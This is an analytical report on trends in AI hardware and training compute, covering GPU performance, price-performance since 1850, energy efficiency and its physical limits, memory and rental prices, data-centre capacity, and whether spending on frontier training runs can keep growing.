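### Peak and achieved speed

No program runs at the peak rate for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates this rate from the boost clock, which a GPU can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. GPUs also spend time waiting for memory and for data from other GPUs, and some steps in an AI model don't use matrix units.

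Engineers usually report the share of the peak rate that a training run achieves. That share was about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which ran on V100s, and 38 to 43% for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, which ran on H100s. Useful work per GPU therefore rose 15-fold, from about 27 to about 400 TFLOP/s, while the peak rate rose only eightfold. The rest of the gain came from engineers keeping the GPUs busier. That source of growth has a limit too, since no program can exceed the peak rate.

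Doubling a chip's peak rate with a shorter number format doesn't guarantee that training will run twice as fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 mostly with 8-bit arithmetic on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China with slower links between GPUs. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.7 million GPU-hours, or roughly 340 TFLOP/s per GPU. That rate is only about 17% of the 8-bit peak, and lower than the rate Meta achieved with 16-bit numbers. The slower links and the design of DeepSeek's model, which sends more data between GPUs, probably explain much of the shortfall.

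### The newest chips

The B300 of 2025, the last GPU in the series, has the same 16-bit rate as the B200 of 2024. Its 4-bit rate is more than 50% higher, at 14,000 TFLOP/s. That is 3.1 times its own 8-bit rate, although halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the B300 is about 1.6 times as powerful as the B200, but a program that needs 16-bit arithmetic runs almost no faster on it.

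Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, continues this pattern. Preliminary specifications from early 2026 list 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as the B200, and 4-bit rates of up to 50,000 TFLOP/s for running models and 35,000 for training them. The 16-bit rate is only about 4,000 TFLOP/s, 1.8 times that of the B200 after two years, or a doubling every 2.4 years. If Rubin performs as specified, it will lower the 16-bit trend slightly, while a chart of each chip's fastest format will show growth speeding up.

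## Does a dollar or a joule still buy more computing each year?

Yes, but the rate depends on the kind of computing. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 30 to 40% more arithmetic each year. Since 2020, the arithmetic these chips do per joule has also grown about 30% a year. (A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.) Ordinary processors' performance per dollar now grows much more slowly, and GPU memory per dollar has grown only 6 to 9% a year. Prices can also rise for a while, as memory prices did in 2026.

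### Price-performance since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from nineteenth-century adding machines to the computers of 2006. He measured each machine's speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. To do this, he linked results from different tests, from addition times to modern benchmark programs. After adjusting for inflation, he found that a calculation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand.

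Almost all of this decline came after the Second World War. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though it couldn't rule out neighbouring years. The table shows Nordhaus's continuously compounded rates converted to yearly growth.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
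| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and Nordhaus could not explain the slow growth before 1985. A forecast made in 1985 by extending the previous decade's trend would have had a dollar buying about 75 times as much computing 20 years later, but on these estimates it bought more than 700,000 times as much.

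In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) tracked the cost of computing on CPUs from 2000 to 2022 by matching scores on the SPEC tests with the chips' inflation-adjusted release prices. Two of their four measures give the speed of a single task, and the other two give the total work a machine completes when running many tasks at once. The table shows how much the cost fell each year, converted from their base-10 logarithms.

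| Period | Average of four measures | Many tasks at once, whole numbers | Official US chip price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 44% | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 22% | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 11% | 3% |

The slowdown is clear, but the average fall in cost of 3% a year for the last period exaggerates it. On one measure, the speed of single tasks with fractional numbers, the cost rose by 15% a year. On the other three, it fell by 5 to 11% a year, an average of about 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work raised the price of processors that handle fractional numbers well, and that shortages after 2020 may have added to this.

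The same authors estimate that the cost of GPU computing fell 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. They also combined CPUs and GPUs into one index, but any single price for computing depends heavily on how much people use each, and they had no data on that. The combined cost fell about 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period, and 17% a year if they made up half.

### Why price trends are hard to measure

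Pilz and colleagues cite estimates by the economist David Byrne and colleagues that prices of Intel's processors fell 42% a year between 2004 and 2013, while performance rose 29% a year. Pilz and colleagues treat these as two separate gains for the buyer, but the 42% must already include the better performance. If actual prices had fallen that fast, the successor to a $500 processor from 2004 would have cost less than $4 in 2013.

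If prices had stayed the same, a 29% gain in performance would have lowered the cost of computing by 22% a year. Coyle and Hampton found almost exactly that rate of decline for running many tasks at once between 2005 and 2015. A quality-adjusted index can fall faster because it estimates the price of a fixed level of performance, and the fastest chips carry a large premium. Suppose that at any moment a chip twice as fast costs a little over four times as much. A given level of performance then gets 42% cheaper each year as it moves down from the top of the range, even though a buyer who spends the same amount each year gets only 29% more performance.

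Official statistics recorded much less of this. The American index compares each model's price with the same model's earlier price. In the mid-2000s Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of old models when it released better ones, so the index changed little. The index in the table also covers many chips other than processors, which explains some of the gap. Coyle and Hampton cite another estimate by Byrne, that statisticians measure about 80% of US electronic equipment production with price indexes whose quality adjustments are based on little or no research.

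The measured growth rate also depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus looked at 30 personal computers that were released within an 11-month period and scored on two office benchmarks. Their performance per dollar rose at an annual rate of 38% on one benchmark and 24% on the other. Neither benchmark weighted its tasks by economic importance.

The price of a GPU can be uncertain. Nvidia does not usually announce a retail price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find a usable launch price for about a third of the GPUs in their collection, so their results per dollar cover only the other two thirds.

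The cost of renting a computer also depends on how many hours a year it runs. Nordhaus converted purchase prices into hourly costs by charging 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. On these assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs 10 cents an hour before electricity. If a data centre runs it day and night, that cost falls to about 2 cents an hour.

### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

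A wafer costs more to process in each new generation of chips, but it also holds more transistors. For decades the number of transistors grew much faster than the cost, so each transistor got cheaper. The "28 nm" generation of 2011 was the last that manufacturers could print mostly with single exposures. Later generations needed several exposures for the finest layers, or new and very expensive lithography machines.

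Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in December 2023 that the cost of a fixed number of logic gates had stayed flat since the 28 nm process. Intel had claimed in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling through its 14 nm and 10 nm processes. The 10 nm figure was a projection, and that process arrived years late.

Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, offer a middle position. They modelled what TSMC would charge to make the same large chip in each of its processes. The price fell about 21% a year from $2,433 at 90 nm to $453 at 28 nm, then about 9% a year to $233 at 7 nm. It was $238 at 5 nm, but that process was new at the time, and prices tend to be highest when a process is new. The estimates suggest that transistors kept getting cheaper for several years after 28 nm, but at less than half the old rate, and that the fall had roughly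 stopped by 2020.

The dispute matters less for AI chips than it might seem. Khan and Mann put a 5 nm wafer at about $17,000, and a wafer has room for about 60 dies as large as Nvidia's. Two such dies would cost under $600, or perhaps twice that if half of them are faulty. Zheng and colleagues use a price of $40,000 for Nvidia's B200, which contains two of these large dies. Memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's profit make up nearly all of that price, so it can change for reasons that have little to do with the cost of a transistor.

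### GPU performance per dollar

Published estimates seem to disagree about how fast GPU computing gets cheaper, partly because some give the yearly fall in price and others the yearly rise in how much computing a dollar buys. The table gives them all in the same measure. The estimate by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues comes from a comparison in Del Sozzo and colleagues' paper.

| Estimate | Format | As published | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
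|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 16-bit | price falls 30% a year | 43% | 1.9 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit | 41% more per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | 16-bit | 30% more per dollar | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Baily and colleagues | 32-bit | price falls 24% a year | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit | 31% more per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 32-bit | 30% more per dollar | 30% | 2.6 years |

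The 32-bit estimates agree closely. The two highest 16-bit estimates include the one-off jump from matrix units, which Epoch AI's trend leaves out. Zheng and colleagues used Epoch AI's data but calculated each GPU's performance per dollar from its fastest 16-bit rate, using matrix units if it had them.

Growth since that jump has been slower. According to Zheng and colleagues, a TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic cost $92 on the V100 of 2017, Nvidia's first GPU with matrix units, and about $18 on the B200 of 2024. The performance a dollar bought grew by about 26% a year, a rate that doubles it in three years. US consumer prices rose by about 28% over the same period, so the growth in constant dollars was about 31% a year. Two GPUs are weak evidence for a trend, but the result is close to Epoch AI's 30%, which looks like the safest rate to extrapolate.

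Memory has improved far less per dollar than arithmetic has. Among Nvidia's best GPUs of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size per dollar grew 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6%. Across all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the figures were 9.0% and 7.8%. At these rates, the memory size or bandwidth a dollar buys doubles every 8 to 13 years. Text generation for a few users at a time depends mainly on bandwidth, so its hardware cost has probably fallen much more slowly than the price of arithmetic.

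The buyer's country can affect computing per dollar more than several years of progress do. Under the American export rules of January 2025, the best Nvidia GPU available in restricted countries was the H20. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 offered 5.2 times as much total processing performance (TPP) per dollar as the H20. When the US approved exports of the H200 to selected customers that December, the gap fell to 2.6 times.

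### The 2026 rise in memory and rental prices

Between 2022 and 2025, the price of ordinary DRAM fell by about 19% a year per gigabyte and about 23% a year per unit of bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the prices of all memory and storage devices then surged in 2026 because of unexpected demand. In January the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise in the first quarter by 55 to 60% for ordinary DRAM and 33 to 38% for flash. The forecast rise for DRAM would cancel more than two years of price declines per gigabyte.

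AI is the main source of the extra demand. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so when manufacturers move production to HBM for GPUs, they make fewer gigabytes in total, and buyers of ordinary DRAM compete for a smaller supply. A new memory factory takes years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly.

Previous shortages ended. DRAM prices more than doubled between mid-2016 and 2018, but had fallen back by the end of 2019 after manufacturers expanded production. Ma and Patterson expect the same pattern this time for ordinary DRAM, but not for HBM. This seems right, because the current price surge looks like a shortage, though it could last for years if demand from AI keeps growing faster than new factories can add supply. HBM's high price has a more lasting cause, the difficulty of making taller stacks.

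GPU rental prices also respond to shortage and competition. Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's cloud prices in the UK fell fastest around late 2013, when Microsoft was entering the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. In June 2025 Amazon cut the standard hourly price of its machines with eight H100s by 44%. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight H200s by 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour (about $5 per GPU). Neither change reflects technical progress, because the machines stayed the same.

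A trend fitted to launch prices does not capture later changes in rental prices. A company that rented H200s in early 2026 got less computing per dollar than it had a few months earlier, even though newer GPUs offered more computing per dollar to anyone who could get them.

### Koomey's law

Electricity is a small part of the cost of buying and running an AI chip. A B200 running at its full 1,000 watts for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Zheng and colleagues assume, and with 40% added for cooling and other overheads, the electricity costs about $3,900, or a tenth of the chip's price. Energy efficiency matters mostly because it limits how much computing fits within a given supply of power and cooling.

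Koomey and colleagues found that the number of calculations a computer performs per joule at full load doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1940s to about 2010, a trend known as Koomey's law. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the energy of one operation in the 1940s at about 100 joules. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 used about 14 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation. That is 43 doublings of efficiency in about 70 years, or one every 1.6 years, although the early machines worked with longer numbers.

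*Sustainable Computing* (2022) reports that a later analysis found the pace had already slowed to one doubling every 2.6 years from 2000. At that rate, efficiency rises 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the original rate. The end of Dennard scaling explains part of the slowdown.

The same analysis found that average efficiency, which includes the time a computer spends idle, had continued to double about every 1.5 years because computers were busier and used less power when idle. Such savings run out once a machine uses almost no power when idle or is never idle, and machines in a busy AI data centre are almost never idle.

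Supercomputers are a useful check because their operators measure power while running a standard test. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, report that the record efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. By November 2025 the record was only about 73 billion.

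This near-standstill is weak evidence about AI chips because the supercomputer test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has cut back on its newest GPUs. The ranking is also voluntary, and operators report their own results.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic per watt grew 55% a year among Nvidia's best GPUs from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 1.57 years. AI chips therefore seem at first to have restored the original Koomey's law, but Zheng and colleagues' figures show that this growth was uneven.

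| GPU | Year | Joules per trillion 16-bit operations | Doubling time since the previous GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 | |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | 1.2 years |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 2.6 years |

Since matrix units arrived, between the P100 and the A100, the efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic has doubled at the slower rate that Koomey found for computers after 2000. The B300 of 2025 is slightly less efficient than the B200 by this measure, because it has the same 16-bit rate but a higher power rating.

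Gains in storage efficiency have slowed in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues found that the idle power per petabyte of large disk drives fell about 20% a year from 2010 to 2016. Helium-filled drives then roughly halved it, but it has since fallen only about 7% a year because the extra disks in each drive take power to spin.

### How far are current chips from the physical limits?

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most that this technology could achieve. They used two methods. One calculates the energy lost in the wires, and the other adds up the main energy costs of a processor designed purely for efficiency. The combined estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules each. (A femtojoule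 is a thousandth of a picojoule.)

Ho and colleagues put this ceiling at roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023, or between seven and eight doublings. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1,100 watts, or about 79 femtojoules per operation. The ceiling is about 370 times as efficient as that, or 8.5 doublings away. This gap is larger even though the B300 is newer, probably because Ho and colleagues converted older chips' ratings to 4 bits differently.

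Landauer's limit is much further off and applies to any technology that erases information. Erasing a bit sets it to a fixed state, whichever of its two states it was in before. That halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature *T* means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

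How far a GPU is from this limit depends on how many bits each operation erases. The table uses one bit as the minimum. Real circuits overwrite many intermediate results, so it also includes an illustrative figure of 100 bits.

| Limit | Doublings from the B300 | Time at one doubling every 1.57 years | Time at one every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS ceiling | 8.5 | 13 years | 22 years |
| Landauer, 100 bits erased per operation | 18 | 28 years | 47 years |
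| Landauer, 1 bit erased per operation | 25 | 39 years | 64 years |

A 16-bit operation on the B200 takes about 440 femtojoules, which is 27 doublings above the energy needed to erase one bit. This 440-femtojoule figure can't be compared directly with the CMOS ceiling, because a 16-bit operation needs much larger circuits than a 4-bit one.

*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* estimates that computers will reach Landauer's limit around 2050 if the original Koomey's law continues. That date is possible if each operation erases about 100 bits, but not if energy efficiency keeps improving at the slower rate of recent years. Conventional chips would reach the CMOS ceiling long before Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues aimed to estimate this ceiling only to within a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings either way. At the recent pace, chips would reach it in 14 to 31 years.

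CMOS falls so far short of Landauer's limit because it stores and sends each bit as a charge on transistors and wires. Charging one micrometre of wire to 0.7 volts takes roughly 0.1 femtojoules, more than 30,000 times the minimum for erasing a bit. At the CMOS ceiling, a whole operation would use only enough energy to charge about two micrometres of such wire. Reaching that ceiling would probably require much lower voltages, which leakage has prevented for 20 years.

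Katti and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that the best systems are already approaching a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues as one of their sources, but Ho and colleagues' figure is nearly 500 times lower. The B300 already uses less than 100 femtojoules per operation in 4-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers take less energy to process, so a floor means little unless the number format is given.

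Katti and colleagues recommend neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by placing memory beside or inside the circuits that calculate and by sending signals only when something changes. In their comparison, Intel's Loihi 2 performs 15 trillion operations per joule and Nvidia's H100 performs 5.65 trillion. That is a gain of 1.4 doublings, although the two chips perform different kinds of operations. The B300 reaches about 12.7 trillion per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, so most of Loihi 2's numerical advantage is already gone. Neuromorphic chips are also hard to program, and the group expects them to suit drones and sensors before data centres.

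Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy than the limit. Such a machine would have to run slowly to keep its losses low, and nobody has built one that competes with an ordinary processor.

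## How much of the growth in AI training compute comes from spending?

Spending accounts for about four fifths of the growth in training compute, the total number of operations that go into training an AI model. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of those runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper arithmetic accounts for the rest. Training compute has outpaced every measure of hardware in the earlier sections only because companies have more than tripled their training budgets each year.

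### The fivefold trend and its missing data

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold. The estimate is based on the five largest language models at any time.

Comparing two individual models gives a slightly lower growth rate. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute rose 1,600-fold between the two models in about five years, or about 4.2-fold a year.

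In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. This probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth, because companies rarely disclose the compute behind their closed models. Epoch AI has tried to find large models with undisclosed compute by matching their benchmark scores to those of models with known compute. That method has become less reliable, since companies have learned to get better scores from smaller training runs.

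If the fivefold rate had continued from Grok 4, the largest training run of November 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, so it could do that much work in 100 days at 30% of peak speed. But several companies share the site and none has published a run of that size, so the fivefold rate is an extrapolation for 2026.

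### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

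Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models made extra post-training far more useful.

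In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training methods. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were already ahead in coding.

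The best models were therefore no longer the largest. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased 56-fold over that period.

Total development spending still rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments, which aren't included in the figures for final training runs.

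Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. Post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months, so it would soon match pre-training compute, and further growth would then require a larger total budget.

### Splitting the growth into dollars, chips and hours

If training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, a dollar buys 5/3.5, or 1.43, times as much compute each year. Because the two factors multiply, spending's share of the growth is calculated with logarithms, as ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 78%. This share doesn't depend much on the exact price trend. It would be 84% if compute per dollar rose only 30% a year, and 75% if it rose 49% a year, Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023.

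An older estimate suggests a larger role for technical progress. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Compute was then growing four- to fivefold a year, so spending explains only a little over half of that growth. The study period begins before GPUs had matrix units, which gave a large one-off gain.

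The growth can also be split into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 1.62-fold a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, more chips or longer runs must account for the remaining factor of 5/1.62, or 3.1. Launch prices also rose about 15% a year, so 3.1 times as many hours of chip use would cost about 3.5 times as much, in line with Epoch AI's cost trend.

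Epoch AI made its own split by fitting a separate trend to each factor, using large models released since 2018.

| Yearly factor | From the GPU trend | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| More chips | 3.1, including longer runs | 1.69 |
| Longer runs | included above | 1.53 |
| Product | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Epoch AI's three factors together give less than the 4.2-fold growth it measured directly, because it lacks some of the figures for many models. Its lower rate for chips, a doubling every two years, is the better guide to current growth. Nvidia's best GPUs have improved at that pace since the company introduced matrix units in 2017. When Epoch AI included models from 2017, the rate rose to about 1.6, probably because some of them were trained on older chips.

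Both splits assume constant utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Among 22 models with known utilisation, Epoch AI found that it rose about 10% a year, which would reduce the factor from 3.1 to 2.8. Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses GPUs inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning's share of training grows, developers need more chips for the same number of operations.

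The first split also assumes that developers keep using 16-bit arithmetic. If they switched entirely to 8-bit arithmetic over five years and got the full doubling in speed, the switch would add about 15% a year and reduce the 3.1 to 2.7.

Training runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for much longer. At 1.53-fold growth a year, a three-month run becomes a six-month run in about 20 months, and a year-long run 20 months after that. Chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a developer that starts later can eventually overtake one that started early. Epoch AI suggests that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Annual growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.3-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

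### Clusters and their power supply

The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that this performance had grown 2.5-fold a year, while the supercomputers' power needs had doubled each year. Epoch AI reports that the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year. Spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in supercomputer performance too.

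Growth has been faster since 2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Colossus 2 now holds that record, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks another site first by power capacity.

| Site | Power for computing, November 2026 | Planned |
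|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | not among the five largest plans |

Each of these sites can draw about as much electricity as the city of San Diego uses on average, or more. Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap between the first two sites is only 10%, so their order is uncertain.

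Construction plans suggest that growth will slow. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to reach the capacity of two million H100s until October 2027. It expected the largest site in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2's current 1.5 million. Power would grow more slowly, by about 1.7-fold a year, as the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

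Companies could add to these plans, but not by much before 2028, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. They could also spread one training run over several sites if the links between the sites were fast enough.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend line

Training compute grew more than twice as fast in an earlier period. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its data ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on two gaming GPUs, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Before 2012 the doubling time had been about two years.

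OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit this, but noted that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". If spending grew tenfold a year, however, it would rise from five million dollars to a trillion in little more than five years.

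AI Impacts cited an argument by the researcher Ryan Carey that the trend would hit physical and financial limits within the decade. According to a calculation in the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, staying on the trend already required a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion.

*AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University report (Lohn and Musser, 2022), calculated the cost of training compute. It measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. Google's cloud service charged about $450 for that amount. The trend line reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million.

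If the trend continued at constant prices, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

The table extends their line at the same 3.4-month doubling time. GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate, since OpenAI didn't publish it.

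| Date | 2018 line, operations | Actual run, operations | Line divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| March 2023 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | GPT-4: about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 80 |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ | Grok 4: about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 |
| November 2026 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | no published estimate | about 3,500 if fivefold growth continued |

A training run on the trend line today would cost about $75 trillion at Lohn and Musser's price for compute. At the early-2026 rental price of about $5 an hour for an H200, it would cost around $20 trillion, even if every GPU ran at its peak rate.

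The critics were right that the trend in training compute would not last, and a simple cost calculation was enough to show it. But they couldn't use that calculation to predict the growth rate that would follow. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms than on additional compute, but companies then increased training compute more than a thousandfold after GPT-3.

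### Who can pay for the next thousandfold increase?

The same method works for today's trend. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $6 billion in mid-2027 and $260 billion in mid-2030. These figures cover only chip use during the run. The developer or its cloud provider has to pay for the whole data centre first.

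Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $250 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times and reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The total, which includes some spending unrelated to AI, is growing about 1.7-fold a year, only half the rate at which training costs have been rising. Part of the spending for 2027 is already committed, because the large sites due to open in 2027 and 2028 are under construction.

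Training runs can grow faster than total investment for a while by taking a larger share of it. That share is still small. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million H100s, more than any single site has. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI capacity will double every year.

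Several constraints could slow spending before that share becomes large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Oracle and the four companies above was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. Memory is another constraint. It makes up nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a lasting shortage would raise the price of new clusters.

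Uncertain returns may constrain spending more. Epoch AI argues that when costs reach hundreds of billions of dollars, investors will expand in steps, checking what each generation of products earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build. This argument for slower growth conflicts with Epoch AI's dashboard, which projects that current trends will continue through 2030. The argument seems stronger than the projection, since a $260 billion training run would cost close to the four companies' entire capital spending in 2024.

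Revenue is the main reason to think spending could keep rising quickly. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in September 2026. If that figure is right, revenue has recently grown at least as fast as training costs. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

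Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), formalises this argument. In the model, investment buys compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The model shows how growth could finance itself, but it can't show that this will happen, because it leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that more compute leads to more automation. It also assumes that a single planner invests for society as a whole. Users can add uncertainty about returns, which may lead the planner to invest more gradually.

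### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

In February 2026, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series on AI scaling, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in AI progress as well as compute. He estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then about tenfold again, because developers had already managed pre-training runs of that larger size. At the pace Epoch AI had estimated, tenfold every four months, growth would use up that room in eight months.

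Ord also doubts that more compute is worth its price. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. At that rate, a year of fivefold growth in compute lowers the error by only 8%. But small reductions in prediction error can still bring large gains in useful skills, so the 8% figure doesn't show how quickly returns will fall.

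AI could keep improving quickly even if training budgets stopped growing. Suppose hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective. Effective compute from a fixed budget would then grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 19 months. Developers have also found new ways to use compute when older ones gave diminishing returns, such as reasoning models.

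This reply is a good reason to doubt that progress will stall, but it allows for the possibility that compute itself may grow more slowly. Ord is probably right about compute, although the large sites due in late 2027 could postpone the slowdown by a year or so. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov similarly expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success.

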